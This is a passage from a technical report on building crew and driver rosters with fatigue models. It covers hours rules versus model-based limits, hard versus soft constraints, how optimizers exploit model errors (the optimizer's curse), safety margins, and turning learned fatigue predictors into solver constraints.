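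Under a percentage limit, adding work can also make a failing duty pass. Suppose a shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. has four bad intervals before dawn. If the crew member starts at 7.30 p.m. instead and sleeps the same hours as before, the duty has 21 intervals, and the four bad ones are only 19% of them. The longer duty passes, although the crew member is just as tired at 5 a.m. and has worked two and a half hours more. An optimizer could lengthen duties in this way to satisfy the rule. Limiting the number of bad minutes, whatever the length of the duty, removes the incentive to do so.

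### A roster for three workers

A control room needs one person on duty from 8 a.m. to 6 a.m. the next day. The work is divided into morning (8 a.m. to 2 p.m.), evening (2 p.m. to 10 p.m.) and night (10 p.m. to 6 a.m.) periods. Three workers are available, and all woke at 7 a.m. after a full night's sleep. Each can do one unbroken shift. Calling a worker in costs $200, and each hour of work costs $30. The company can also pay the night worker $60 to nap from 2 p.m. to 4 p.m.

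The hours rule allows shifts of up to 12 hours and requires 10 hours off between them. The model limit requires predicted KSS to stay at or below 7 at all times on duty. KSS is predicted with the same refitted three-process equations as in the night-shift example.

| Candidate shift | Hours | Cost | Highest KSS | Hours rule | Model limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 6 | $380 | 4.2 | Pass | Pass |
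| Evening | 8 | $440 | 5.3 | Pass | Pass |
| Night, no nap | 8 | $440 | 7.5 | Pass | Fail |
| Night after a nap | 8 | $500 | 6.9 | Pass | Pass |
| Morning and evening | 14 | $620 | 5.3 | Fail | Pass |
| Evening and night | 16 | $680 | 7.5 | Fail | Fail |
| All 22 hours | 22 | $860 | 7.5 | Fail | Fail |

The optimizer picks the cheapest set of permitted shifts that covers the morning, evening and night once each.

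| Limits in force | Cheapest plan | Cost | Longest shift | Highest KSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One worker does everything | $860 | 22 h | 7.5 |
| Hours rule | Three shifts, no nap | $1,260 | 8 h | 7.5 |
| Model limit | One 14-hour day, one night after a nap | $1,120 | 14 h | 6.9 |
| Both | Three shifts, with the nap | $1,320 | 8 h | 6.9 |

The model limit alone gives a cheaper plan than the hours rule, with less predicted fatigue. The saving comes from a 14-hour day, which adds nothing to the predicted KSS score because the three-process model leaves out time on task. The hours rule prevents that shift but lets someone work a night shift after 15 hours awake. Only the two limits together rule out both shifts, and the resulting plan costs $60 more than the one under the hours rule alone.

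With a soft limit, the schedule depends on the price set on each hour above the limit. Without the nap, the night worker is above 7 for four and a half hours, from about 1.30 a.m. until the end of the shift. The optimizer will include the $60 nap only if the price is more than $13.33 an hour, so at $10 an hour it leaves the nap out.

The roster with both limits fails on the second day. The night worker finished at 6 a.m., so the 10-hour rule keeps her off the morning and evening shifts. The other two workers can't cover all three shifts, so she would have to work the night again. If each duty is scored from a fully rested start, she passes with 6.9 as before. If the software carries her fatigue state forward, it predicts that she sleeps from 7 a.m. to about 11 a.m., naps again at 2 p.m., and reaches 7.02 before dawn. A hard limit rules out this roster for an excess of 0.02 points, so the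 company needs a fourth worker, although the model's typical error for a single aircrew rating was 1.42 points. A soft limit would add almost no penalty for the same excess.

### Optimizers with a fatigue model inside

Hellerström, Eriksson and colleagues (2010), in *The Best Rest*, ran much the same comparison on real timetables. They worked for Jeppesen and Boeing and used Boeing's alertness model, which scores alertness from 0 to 10,000. They had an optimizer build crew schedules for the Airbus A320 short-haul timetables of China Southern, Lufthansa and Northwest under the Chinese, European or American hours rules. They then removed every rule on flying, duty and rest, and required the optimizer only to avoid flights below a minimum alertness.

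The model-only plans needed fewer resources than the plans under any of the three sets of rules. They also had more flying hours per duty day, except on the Chinese timetable, where the plan under the American rules had more. The worst flights in the model-only plans also had higher predicted alertness. The American rules of the time, which had no real limit on duty length and allowed rests as short as eight hours, protected alertness least.

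Pilots would not necessarily accept a model-only plan. When Hellerström and colleagues checked one against the hours rules, it broke the minimum rest after a duty 475 times, the maximum flying time in a duty 393 times and the maximum duty time 172 times. They interpreted frequent violations of a rule as a sign that it reduces productivity without protecting alertness. The toy roster suggests that some of those rules might instead cover something the model leaves out.

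They used the comparison to rewrite the Chinese rules instead of replacing them. They found loopholes by rewarding an optimizer for finding the most tiring legal schedules, and used the violations in the model-only plan to decide which rules to relax. They tried nine changes and kept five. The new rules barred pilots from reporting for duty twice in 24 hours and shortened duties that ran into the period from 11 p.m. to 3.30 a.m. In exchange, they loosened the limits on flying time and on rest after a duty, and added a cap on the duty that follows a short rest. Average flying time per day rose by 6%, from 5 hours 59 minutes to 6 hours 21 minutes, and the alertness of the worst flights rose by 250 to 700 points. The alertness scale's developers tied it to the KSS, and if it maps evenly onto the KSS range from 9 to 1, the gain is about 0.2 to 0.6 of a KSS point. The revised rules remain simple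 to check, and the optimizer needs no fatigue model to apply them.

In trucking, *Behavioral Logistics and Fatigue Management in Vehicle Routing and Scheduling Problems* (2016), a Virginia Tech dissertation, added a minimum alertness to the US hours rules. Bowden and Ragsdale (2018), in *The truck driver scheduling problem with fatigue monitoring*, published on the same problem. The route is fixed, and the software chooses how long the driver rests at each stop so as to finish the week's deliveries as early as possible. It calculates three-process alertness every 15 minutes of driving, since the lowest score can fall between two stops. The dissertation reports averages over 30 invented routes:

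| Minimum alertness | Length of trip | Increase | Lowest alertness on the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, hours rules only | 99.2 h | – | 7.9 |
| 7.07 | 99.2 h | 0.02% | 7.9 |
| 8.15 | 100.4 h | 1.2% | 8.3 |
| 9.24 | 104.7 h | 5.5% | 9.3 |

Cost rises faster than the benefit measured on the KSS. By the refitted conversion, the 1.2% cost increase lowers sleepiness by about 0.2 of a KSS point, and the 5.5% increase lowers it by about 0.6. The calculation assumes that drivers sleep without interruption in every long rest, up to 10 hours, even in the daytime. Daytime sleep is usually much shorter, so the real schedules would probably be more tiring than the table suggests, and meeting a given limit would cost more.

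Because the alertness limit made the problem nonlinear, the software used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best schedules found so far, and penalized each violation. The search can therefore return a schedule that breaks a limit defined as hard in the formula, unless a separate check follows.

*Long-Haul Vehicle Routing and Scheduling with Biomathematical Fatigue Constraints* plans the route as well as the rests. It compares fatigue constraints alone with fatigue constraints plus hours rules, and concludes that hours rules sometimes fail to produce schedules that reduce fatigue. *Airline crew pairing with fatigue* (Yildiz, Gzara and Elhedhli, 2017) addresses the pairing problem for aircrew. Şahinkaya and Oktal (2021) kept their rostering model linear by adding risk factors, such as the number of flights, the time of day and consecutive flights, instead of a full fatigue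 model.

*Research on optimization of flight crew scheduling considering pilot fatigue* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) combines column generation with a three-process type of fatigue model and tests the resulting optimizer on an airline's data. The optimizer reduces both schedule cost and the hours that crews work while fatigued. After comparing several versions, the paper concludes that a soft constraint on fatigued hours balances the two aims better than a hard one.

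### Who measures the gain

Most of these results have the same weakness. The researchers report improvement in the same model score that the optimizer was set to raise. Hellerström and colleagues call the better alertness of their model-only plans "not surprising", and they warn that airlines had not yet fully validated the model in operation. An optimizer that exploited the model's errors would do just as well in such a test.

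A partial remedy is to score the finished schedules with a model that the optimizer did not use. Goel and Vidal (2014) did something close to this in *Hours of Service Regulations in Road Freight Transport*. Their optimizer planned truck routes for the same test problems under each country's hours rules, minimizing only the distance driven. They then estimated the schedules' accident risk with a calculator from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which accounts for lost sleep, shift times and breaks. The table compares the total length of the schedules with the length when no rules apply, and sets the risk under the basic European rules at 1.

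| Rules | Extra schedule time | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 7% | 1.06 |
| US, before July 2013 | 10% | 1.04 |
| US, from July 2013 | 13% | 1.03 |
| EU, with all optional rules | 14% | 1.03 |
| Australia, accredited carriers | 15% | 1.10 |
| EU, basic rules | 23% | 1.00 |
| Australia, standard | 23% | 1.08 |

Outside Australia, stricter rules led to lower risk. Schedules under the basic European rules took about 15% longer than under the Canadian rules and covered 3.4% more distance, but had about 6% less predicted risk. The Australian rules were worse on both counts, mainly because they allow rests of only seven hours. Goel and Vidal found the largest differences on a set of problems with very little spare time, where the risk ranged from 1.07 to 1.42. A rule may matter much more on a tight timetable than on an easy one, so a company should test its limit on its busiest weeks.

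Goel later estimated that cutting the daily driving limit in the United States from 11 hours to 10 would reduce accident risk by about 5% and raise transport costs by less than 1%, as telematique.eu (2013) reports. A 9-hour limit would reduce risk by up to 10% and raise costs by less than 2%. These are also a model's estimates, but tightening an ordinary hours rule may be as cheap as adding a fatigue model.

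Rodrigues and colleagues propose three weekly caps for Brazilian crews, on duty hours, flights and long waits. All three are sums, so an optimizer can enforce them exactly. The measures behind the caps accounted for 70% of the highest predicted fatigue ratings and 61% of the highest predicted sleepiness ratings in the 2023 rosters. The software would still need a limit on night work, because a crew can work well under 44 hours a week with every hour at night.

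### Choosing between a hard limit and a price

A hard limit guarantees that every accepted plan has a passing score, but not that the crew is alert. Hard rules can even increase fatigue. Jeppesen gives the example of very long layovers and advises airlines to test for such rules by running alternative schedules.

A soft limit fits the accident evidence better in one respect. Hursh and colleagues found no score at which railroad accident risk suddenly rises, so a schedule scoring 69 is hardly more dangerous than one scoring 71. A hard limit at 70 rules out the first and allows the second, while making no distinction between 71 and 95. A penalty that increases with the depth and length of the fatigue can follow how risk actually changes.

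But somebody has to set the price, and basing it on the expected cost of accidents makes it very low. If the chance of an accident on an ordinary shift is 1 in 100,000, and an accident costs $0.60 million, the railroad average when the crew is not badly fatigued, the expected cost is $6 a shift. Even if fatigue multiplies that by 4.3, the highest estimate from the railroad study, the cost is about $26, so avoiding the fatigue is worth about $20 a shift, less than the $60 nap. The figure would be much higher for an airliner full of passengers, and it leaves out the workers' health and any harm to them on the drive home. A company that adopts a hard limit is in effect deciding that avoiding fatigue is worth more than this estimate.

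A soft limit also lets the optimizer shift fatigue from one person to another. If it adds up fatigued hours across the roster, six hours for one pilot count the same as one hour each for six pilots. The optimal plan may well put all six on the pilot whose base has the fewest alternatives. Increasing the penalty for each additional hour reduces this problem, and a hard cap per person removes it.

Penalties are also easier to weaken than hard limits. An inspector can rescore a roster to check whether it breaks a hard limit, but has no simple way to tell whether a $50 penalty should have been $500. A manager who is short of staff can lower the penalty, and the software will still treat every roster it produces as acceptable.

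A planner can combine a hard limit with a penalty. For railroad work, the accident data would support a hard limit at a FAST score of about 60, since most of the measurable extra risk lies below it, and a penalty on hours worked at scores between 60 and 70 that rises as the score falls. Hours rules would always remain hard constraints. In an emergency, the planner could then lower the penalty but still could not schedule anyone below the FAST limit.

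## Stopping the optimizer from exploiting errors in the model

When tiring rosters are cheaper, an optimizer tends to select those whose fatigue the model underestimates, because the fatigue limit excludes the other tiring rosters. A planner who draws up one roster and then checks it against the model encounters these errors only by chance. The effect grows with the number of rosters the optimizer compares.

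### One unsafe roster, then twenty

Suppose a roster's true FAST score is 65, below the minimum of 70, and the model's error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The roster will wrongly pass if the model overestimates its score by more than 5 points, which happens 31% of the time.

Suppose an optimizer has 20 such rosters to choose from, all with a true score of 65 and all cheaper than any safe roster. If the model's errors on them are independent, the chance that it rejects all 20 is 0.6915^20, or about 0.0006. At least one unsafe roster therefore passes 99.9% of the time, and the optimizer picks one that does. The average predicted score among rosters that pass is 76, so the chosen one may not look like a borderline case.

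The table shows the chance that at least one unsafe roster passes. The assumption of independent errors matters most. Two rosters that differ by one swapped shift will have nearly the same error. The optimizer can't exploit an error that all the candidates share by choosing among them, so 20 unsafe rosters with identical errors are no more likely to produce a pass than one.

| Unsafe rosters compared | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
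|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 5 | 84% | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 85% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99% | 71% |

Correlation weakens the effect, but a longer search restores much of it, and real optimizers compare far more than 1,000 rosters. The assumed standard deviation of 10 is plausible because FAST scores for hours with similar FAID scores varied by about that much. The example also assumes that unsafe rosters are cheaper. If a safe roster costs less, the optimizer picks it and the errors do no harm.

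### The optimizer's curse

Decision theorists know a closely related effect. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect the result to fall short of the estimate, even if each estimate is right on average. With three equally good options, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten options by 1.54 (figures reproduced in Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*). If a planner picked the best-scoring of ten equally tiring rosters, and the scores had errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner would look about 15 points better than it is, on average.

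The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) changed its size for three options spaced one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. Rosters that compete on cost are often nearly equal in fatigue, which is when the disappointment is largest.

A wider problem is Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation in the 1970s that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The accident records behind the FAST threshold date from 2003 to 2005, before US rules gave railroads a reason to tune their schedules to the score, so the link between score and risk may be weaker in schedules that an optimizer has tuned.

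*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the loss can be in three simulated systems: a methane reactor, a chemical plant and a city water network. The researchers replaced each system's true limits with learned approximations, added a safety margin large enough to cover about 90% of randomly chosen cases, and then let an optimizer search for the cheapest design or operating plan.

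| System | Optimizer's choices that broke the true limit, no margin | With the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The margin worked as promised on random cases but gave almost no protection in the cases the optimizer chose. In a further test on the reactor and the plant, a margin of this kind covered as few as 17% of the optimizer's choices. In almost every run it covered a larger share of random points that were just as close to the limit, so closeness to the limit doesn't explain the failure.

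None of these systems involves fatigue, but most validation studies of fatigue models resemble the random-case test because they measure people on schedules a company already runs. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents search for better wing designs, gives one reason this is not enough. The approximate model's errors are largest far from the data used to fit it, and optimization pushes designs away from that data.

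### Errors that repeat

An optimizer doesn't need luck if the model makes the same mistake every time. Because of FAID's seven-day window, its score stops rising after a week of identical shifts. ITSR listed patterns that never reach a score of 80, however long they continue:

| Shift, repeated without a day off | Highest FAID score | FAID's own sleep estimate per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 05:45–13:45 | 79 | 6.0 h |
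| 19:30–03:30 | 79 | 5.6 h |
| 23:30–05:30 | 79 | 4.6 h |
| 21:30–05:30 | 100 | 4.3 h |

With a limit of 80, an optimizer would reject the last pattern and could schedule the third indefinitely, although the two differ by only 0.3 hours of sleep. Impairment from such short nights builds up, as in the Van Dongen experiment.

ITSR advised operators to look at the sleep estimate as well as the score. An optimizer can use the estimate as a second constraint with almost no extra computation. A minimum of 5 hours, FAID's default setting, removes the third pattern. A minimum of 6 hours, which ITSR says has some support for highly safety-critical tasks, also removes the second. The early shifts still pass, so the planner also needs a rule on days off.

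### Naps that exist only in the software

A schedule can also pass because somebody changes what goes into the model. An association of U.S. short-line railroads wanted relief from the rule on rest after six consecutive working days, but the Federal Railroad Administration refused it for shifts that ran between midnight and 6 a.m., citing a lack of data on fatigue. In work supported by the association, Sherry (2018), in *Identification of Fatigue Countermeasures for the Short Line Railroad Industry*, collected sleep logs from 43 workers and scored them with FAST. He then added naps to the schedules in the software and scored them again, but nobody measured crews taking the naps.

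One of these workers usually worked from 11 p.m. to 8 or 9 a.m. In Sherry's modelled versions, he took naps during the first three weeks and none in the fourth. Following the passenger railroads' test, the table counts shifts with at least 20% of the time below 70.

| Version of the schedule | Shifts that fail |
|---|---|
| As worked, with logged sleep | 10 of 18 |
| Modelled, weeks with 60-minute naps | 2 of 16 |
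| Modelled, weeks with 90-minute naps | 0 of 16 |
| Modelled, week without naps | 4 of 4 |

Over the whole schedule, the share of time below 70 fell from 23% as worked to 8% in the model with 90-minute naps, but naps were not the only difference. The modelled version also adds a sixth night in some weeks and probably assumes different daytime sleep. In the fourth week, when the duty times were the same and neither version included naps, the worker spent 0 to 16% of each shift below 70 according to his log and 31 to 48% in the 90-minute model. Comparing the modelled weeks with and without naps is fairer, and it makes the naps look even more important.

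By the model's own figures, the schedule goes from passing every shift to failing every shift if the crew skips the naps. If crews skip the nap one night in five, perhaps because a train is late or the only place to lie down is a locomotive seat, about a fifth of the shifts could be over the limit while the planning system records all of them as safe. These errors don't cancel out, because skipping a nap never makes anyone more alert at 5 a.m.

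For another night worker, 60-minute naps helped much less. In four of the five shifts with naps, the score was still below 70 for about 30 to 50% of the time. Sherry called the result acceptable because each shift's average score stayed above 70, which is a much easier test. Sherry and Philbrick (2016), in *Results of FAST-FAID Fatigue Model Calibration*, say naps help only if workers also follow good sleep habits before and during the six nights.

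An optimizer that can add naps freely will add them wherever a shift would otherwise fail. To prevent this, the software could require every schedule to pass both at 70 with the nap and at a lower limit, such as 60, without it. The software could also count naps only at sites where the company has measured how often crews take them. Both options leave some night work uncovered or make it more expensive to cover.

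### Do real rosters gather at the limit?

If optimizers push schedules towards a limit, the scores of real schedules should cluster just inside it. Published counts are hard to find, and the available evidence is indirect. Jeppesen describes airlines re-timing flights to fall just below the legal limits so that they can use two pilots instead of three. In its example, the crew reports at 5 p.m. and lands at a difficult airport 11 hours later. CHIRP, a British confidential reporting programme for aviation, published a crew member's complaint that airlines treat flight time limits as targets when they build rosters.

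These accounts make clustering at legal limits plausible, but they don't show how common it is, and they concern hours rather than model scores. ITSR mentions scores bunching just under a limit only as a possible distortion, and recommends narrow scoring intervals so that analysts can see the full distribution. Any company that scores its rosters already has the data to check for bunching. A sudden drop in the number of shifts just past the limit would show that the planning process had adapted to it, but not that the people on those shifts were dangerously tired.

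### What a safety margin costs

The simplest defence is to set the limit higher than 70. How much higher depends on how many rosters the optimizer compares and how much risk the company accepts. These are the FAST limits needed in the example with independent errors:

| Unsafe rosters compared | Limit that keeps the chance of one passing at 31% | Limit that keeps it at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 81 |
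| 20 | 86 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 104 |

With 20 rosters, a margin of 16 points restores the 31% chance that a single roster had. The calculation solves 1 − (1 − p)^20 = 0.31 for p, the pass rate for each roster, which is about 1.8%, and then finds the score that an error would exceed that often. With 1,000 rosters, the 5% limit is above 100, so almost no schedule could pass. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the limit for 20 rosters at 31% is only about 76, so it is worth measuring the correlation before choosing a margin.

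A 16-point margin would raise the limit from 70 to 86. By the work-time figures in the 2006 railroad study, the higher limit would rule out between a third and a little over half of the crews' work, up from about a fifth. It would also reject a roster with a true score of 80 about 72% of the time, up from 16%.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the planner expected beforehand. Suppose cheap rosters have true scores averaging 65, with a standard deviation of 5, and the model's error has a standard deviation of 10. The planner should then keep only a fifth of any difference from 65. A cheap roster that the model scores at 78 has an expected true score of 67.6, and it would need a score of 90 to reach 70. The method removes the bias if the assumed distributions are right, but Ben-Haim asks where they are supposed to come from. A company could estimate them by measuring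 fatigue on its cheapest rosters, but that takes about as much work as testing those rosters.

Margins are easier to choose on a scale with a plain meaning. On one British index, a score of 20 means that about 20 in 100 people working the shift would struggle to stay awake, according to *Fatigue* (Basacik, 2018), slides from the British rail safety body RSSB.

### Worst cases and second models

A planner can also require a roster to pass under several assumptions about sleep instead of one. For each roster, the software scores a short list of cases s, such as a missed nap, a two-hour commute or an earlier body clock, and requires

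E(roster, s) ≥ 70.01 for every s on the list

where E is the lowest FAST score during duty. Five cases take five times as much scoring, which is affordable if the software scores complete sequences of work. The main cost is in rejected plans. In the control-room example, the night worker met the limit only with a nap. If the list includes a missed nap, no available plan covers the night, and the company has to hire someone or shorten the shift. The list also protects only against the cases somebody thought of.

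A second model gives only limited protection if the optimizer can search against both. If the second model has the same spread of error as the first and their errors are independent, an unsafe roster has a 9.5% chance of passing both, and there is an 86% chance that at least one of 20 such rosters will.

The second model is more useful outside the search. The optimizer uses only the first model, and the planner then checks the finished roster with the second. In the same example, the unsafe roster passes this check 31% of the time. But a planner who reruns the optimizer whenever the check fails makes the second model part of the search again. After five different unsafe rosters, the chance that at least one has passed is 84%.

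Two real models would do worse, because their errors overlap. Sherry and Philbrick found a correlation of −0.73 between FAST and FAID over 10,795 half-hours of passenger-railroad work, so each accounts for 53% of the variation in the other. The remaining variation is not all independent information, because it includes errors in both models. Both also leave out events at home, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a worker is rested.

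### Hours rules and familiar schedules

Hours rules cover what a fatigue model leaves out, and they have no measurement error for an optimizer to exploit. The optimizer may fill every shift to the legal maximum, but it can't find a 14-hour shift that the software counts as 12. A cap on consecutive nights would stop the FAID pattern of endless 23:30 to 05:30 shifts. Each rule forbids some safe work, and a planner can estimate how much worse the schedule gets by running the optimizer with and without the rule.

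Another defence is to keep the optimizer close to schedules that people have worked. The software could allow only start times, rest lengths and runs of night shifts that appear in the company's records, because the model's accuracy is best known there. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) offers a way to judge such restrictions by measuring a learned constraint's error at the solution the optimizer picks instead of its average error.

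Thind and colleagues tested a simple version that kept each variable within the range of the training data, and compared it with other methods on equal budgets. At the largest budget, 20 to 28% of its choices still broke the true limit. Limiting each variable separately allows unusual combinations, such as the earliest start after the shortest rest following the longest run of nights. A stricter version also limited combinations, but on two of the three systems even its lowest-budget setting needed between 1.03 and 4.77 times the largest budget. These restrictions also keep a roster optimizer from proposing anything very new, which may be what the company bought it to do.

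### Testing optimized rosters on people

The most direct defence is to let the optimizer produce rosters, have people work them, and measure how tired they are. Thind and colleagues did the equivalent in simulation. To keep the failure rate to 12% or less, they had the optimizer solve 300 new problems, checked each answer against the true limit, and accepted a margin only if at most 19 answers failed. On further problems, answers found with the accepted margins failed at most 5% of the time, compared with 13 to 20% for the rejected margins.

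A company could start smaller. If 12% of an optimizer's rosters were unsafe, 24 randomly chosen rosters in a row would all be safe less than 5% of the time. So 24 passes with no failures would be good evidence that the rate is below 12%. To show that it is below 5%, the company would need 59 passes with no failures.

People are harder to measure than a simulated reactor. A single sleepiness rating differs from the model's average by about 1.65 points on the KSS, so a planner would want to average ratings from perhaps ten people on each roster, which would reduce the difference to about half a point. Testing 24 rosters would then take 240 people. The result would also apply only to the optimizer and settings the company tested. Thind and colleagues warn that a different solver, or the same solver with different starting points, may return different answers, and those would need their own tests.

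Some companies have relied on thresholds without this kind of evidence. After two freight trains collided at Jumperkine, Western Australia, in December 2019, the ATSB found that the operator, Pacific National, used FAID limits of 80 for single-driver trains and 100 for other operations. Pacific National had not checked whether drivers on rosters within those limits were rested enough to drive. The company later agreed to review its use of FAID. It also tried a wearable fatigue monitor on its drivers, but judged the device too unreliable to adopt more widely.

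## Using a learned model of the person in place of a hand-built one

Hand-built equations describe an average person, and people differ a great deal. Learning from data could correct for this, but engineers use "learned" for several methods. They can fit a hand-built model's parameters to one person, keep its physiology and learn only what the equations miss, or train a general machine-learning predictor on data from sensors, speech or rosters. The less physiology a model contains, the more its accuracy depends on whether the training data included schedules like the ones the optimizer will propose.

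### Fitting a hand-built model to one person

The simplest fit adds a personal offset to the average score. The aircrew ratings that Ingre and colleagues collected imply that people's general sleepiness has a standard deviation of about 0.84 points on the KSS. Once that level is known, a single rating still differs from the prediction by about 1.42 points. A Bayesian fit starts from an offset of zero and moves towards the person's own data as ratings arrive. If n ratings average d points above the model's predictions, and their errors are independent, then

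offset = d × n / (n + 2.9)

where 2.9 is 1.42² divided by 0.84². Suppose a pilot's ratings average 1.5 points above the predictions, and the company wants the pilot's expected KSS to stay at or below 7:

| Ratings so far | Weight on the pilot's own data | Estimated offset | Limit on the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| 12 | 81% | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 91% | 1.4 | 5.6 |

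The formula discounts a few unusual ratings, the same remedy Smith and Winkler propose for the optimizer's curse. But even a perfect offset would reduce the typical error only from 1.65 points to 1.42, because most of the error varies from one occasion to the next.

US Army researchers fit several parameters of the Unified Model of Performance to a person's reaction times. *An improved methodology for individualized performance prediction of sleep-deprived individuals* (2009) describes an earlier Bayesian method that is based on the two-process model and can start from a person's first test. *2B-Alert App* (2018) reports a trial of the Army's approach on a phone. Twenty-one people stayed awake for 62 hours and took a reaction-time test every three hours. After 12 tests, the app predicted their performance over the last 24 hours about as well as it did with all the tests.

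Twelve tests at that spacing take 33 hours, which no employer could ask of staff every month. One session might be enough if a person's response to sleep loss is stable. *Can a mathematical model predict an individual's trait-like response* gives evidence that it is. Models fitted to people during total sleep loss predicted the same people's performance during restricted sleep, and vice versa, with up to 50% less error on average than a group-average model. This does not establish whether a model fitted in a sleep-loss experiment also predicts performance at work.

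*Assessment of the unified model of performance* (2022) tested the model on 301 people from 12 studies. The typical error was 43 milliseconds for group averages and 64 milliseconds for individuals. The individual error is higher partly because one person's results are noisier than a group's average, so it doesn't mean that personal fitting made predictions worse. The individual version worked for 81% of people, so a planner would need another limit for roughly one worker in five.

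### Learning what the equations leave out

A hybrid model keeps the physiological score and adds a learned correction:

predicted KSS = hand-built score + r(workload, flights, other inputs)

Training fits r to the gap between the score and the measurements. Workload is an obvious candidate input to r, since the number of recent flights predicted Brazilian crews' ratings about as well as SAFTE did. For a hard limit, a designer could allow r to add fatigue but never subtract it. An error in r could then rule out safe work, but it could not allow a duty that the hand-built model rules out.

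A learned model can also supply the input to a hand-built one. *Forecasting psychomotor vigilance test performance from facial videos* (Abe, 2025) describes how Subramaniyan and colleagues replaced reaction-time tests with one minute of face video. A statistical model estimated reaction time from the eyes and face, and the hand-built Unified Model used the estimate to forecast later performance. The team analysed the first 42 hours of a 62-hour sleep-loss experiment with 26 people. The forecasts were more accurate than those based on group averages but less accurate than those based on real tests. Abe warns that estimates from video are still fairly inaccurate and that the method needs trials outside the laboratory.

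Researchers have also combined a conservative linear model with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and is better at finding peaks of impairment. They trained the combined model on sleep, test and demographic data from 44 healthy inpatients in sleep-loss experiments. It fitted the data better than earlier published models, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform on a working roster.

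Newer networks include the physiology more directly. *DyssomniaNN* (2026) uses the two-process equations to drive a simulated network of neurons, and compares the network's electrical activity with recordings of people asleep. This tests whether the simulation resembles sleep, but doesn't give a planner an error figure for alertness at work.

### Predicting fatigue from sensors and speech

In *Estimating vigilance from the pre-work shift sleep using an under-mattress sleep sensor*, Manners, Kemps and colleagues (2024) used an ensemble of decision trees and data from 24 volunteers to predict performance on simulated night shifts from the sleep just before each shift. The typical error was 19.9 milliseconds for reaction time (standard deviation 41.6) and 7.2 for lapses (standard deviation 12.3). Always predicting the average would give an error about as large as the standard deviation, so the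 sensor data roughly halved the error for reaction time and cut it by about two fifths for lapses.

The model identified 84% of the tests with five or more lapses. Manners and colleagues judged its performance comparable to that of current fatigue models that rely on hand-entered sleep data. But every shift ran from midnight to 8 a.m., after a chance to sleep from 10 a.m. to 7 p.m., so the data include no early starts or short rests, which an optimizer would soon propose. Like any reading taken just before work, the prediction also comes too late to affect the roster.

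Consumer devices could supply the sleep data. *Sleep-inducing algorithms* cites tests in which the WHOOP band agreed with brain recordings on whether the wearer was asleep 86 to 90% of the time, and the Oura ring about 92%. But someone who sleeps well is asleep for most of the night, so a device that recorded the whole night as sleep would also score highly.

Predicting fatigue in new people is harder than predicting it on new nights for people already in the training data. Kumar et al. (2025) used machine learning to detect sleep deprivation from brain activity, and accuracy fell when they tested it on people who were not in the training data. A buyer should therefore ask for the model's error on new people. Small samples make such tests weak. In *Predicting Fatigue and Psychophysiological Test Performance from Speech for Safety-Critical Environments*, Baykaner, Huckvale and colleagues (2015)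 predicted test scores to within 5 to 12% from the voices of seven aerospace staff who stayed awake for 60 hours. They calculated 1,093 features from each of only 74 recordings, so a model could easily fit chance patterns.

Sensors can also fail in the workplace. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 drivers in a simulator and six on a real train, before and after an hour of a demanding memory task. Heart-rate variability and breathing rate changed as expected in both settings. Brain activity, skin conductance and blink duration showed no clear pattern, and vibration and poor connections disrupted recording on the train. The blink result is compatible with the face-video study, because a memory task and two nights without sleep produce different kinds of fatigue.

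Most of the 60 wearable studies that Adão Martins and colleagues reviewed were short laboratory experiments, and most of the models only sorted people into two groups, such as drowsy and alert. Such a model can trigger an alarm, but a planner can't use it to cap fatigue at a chosen level.

### Turning a trained model into a constraint

*Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) defines constraint learning as embedding a trained model in an optimization problem. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) cites a survey of the field by Fajemisin, Maragno and den Hertog. It also cites work that embeds learned models of toxicity in radiotherapy planning, which is another case of building a bodily limit into an optimizer.

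A decision tree is the easiest model to convert. Suppose a tree predicts KSS from r, the hours of rest before a night shift (8 to 24, in half-hour steps), and n, the number of consecutive nights so far (1 to 6):

- Leaf A: rest of 11 hours or less, KSS 7.4
- Leaf B: more than 11 hours of rest and at most two nights, KSS 6.2
- Leaf C: more than 11 hours of rest and three nights or more, KSS 7.1

The solver gets a variable for each leaf that is 1 if the shift falls in that leaf and 0 if not:

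z_A + z_B + z_C = 1

r ≤ 11 + 13 × (1 − z_A)

r ≥ 8 + 3.5 × (z_B + z_C)

n ≤ 2 + 4 × (1 − z_B)

n ≥ 3 × z_C

7.4 z_A + 6.2 z_B + 7.1 z_C ≤ 7

Each condition applies only when its leaf is chosen. For example, if z_A is 0, the second line just requires r to be at most 24. The last line leaves only leaf B, so the tree reduces to two rules: at least 11.5 hours of rest, and no more than two nights in a row. An inspector could check both with a calendar. The tree's weakness is that its score drops suddenly between 11 and 11.5 hours of rest, so an optimizer will probably schedule many rests of exactly 11.5 hours.

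A forest is much larger. With 500 trees of 32 leaves each, the solver needs 16,000 such variables for every shift.

Small neural networks often use units that output h = max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of the inputs. If a always lies between L (below zero) and U (above zero), one variable z that is either 0 or 1 makes the unit linear:

h ≥ a, h ≥ 0, h ≤ U × z, h ≤ a − L × (1 − z)

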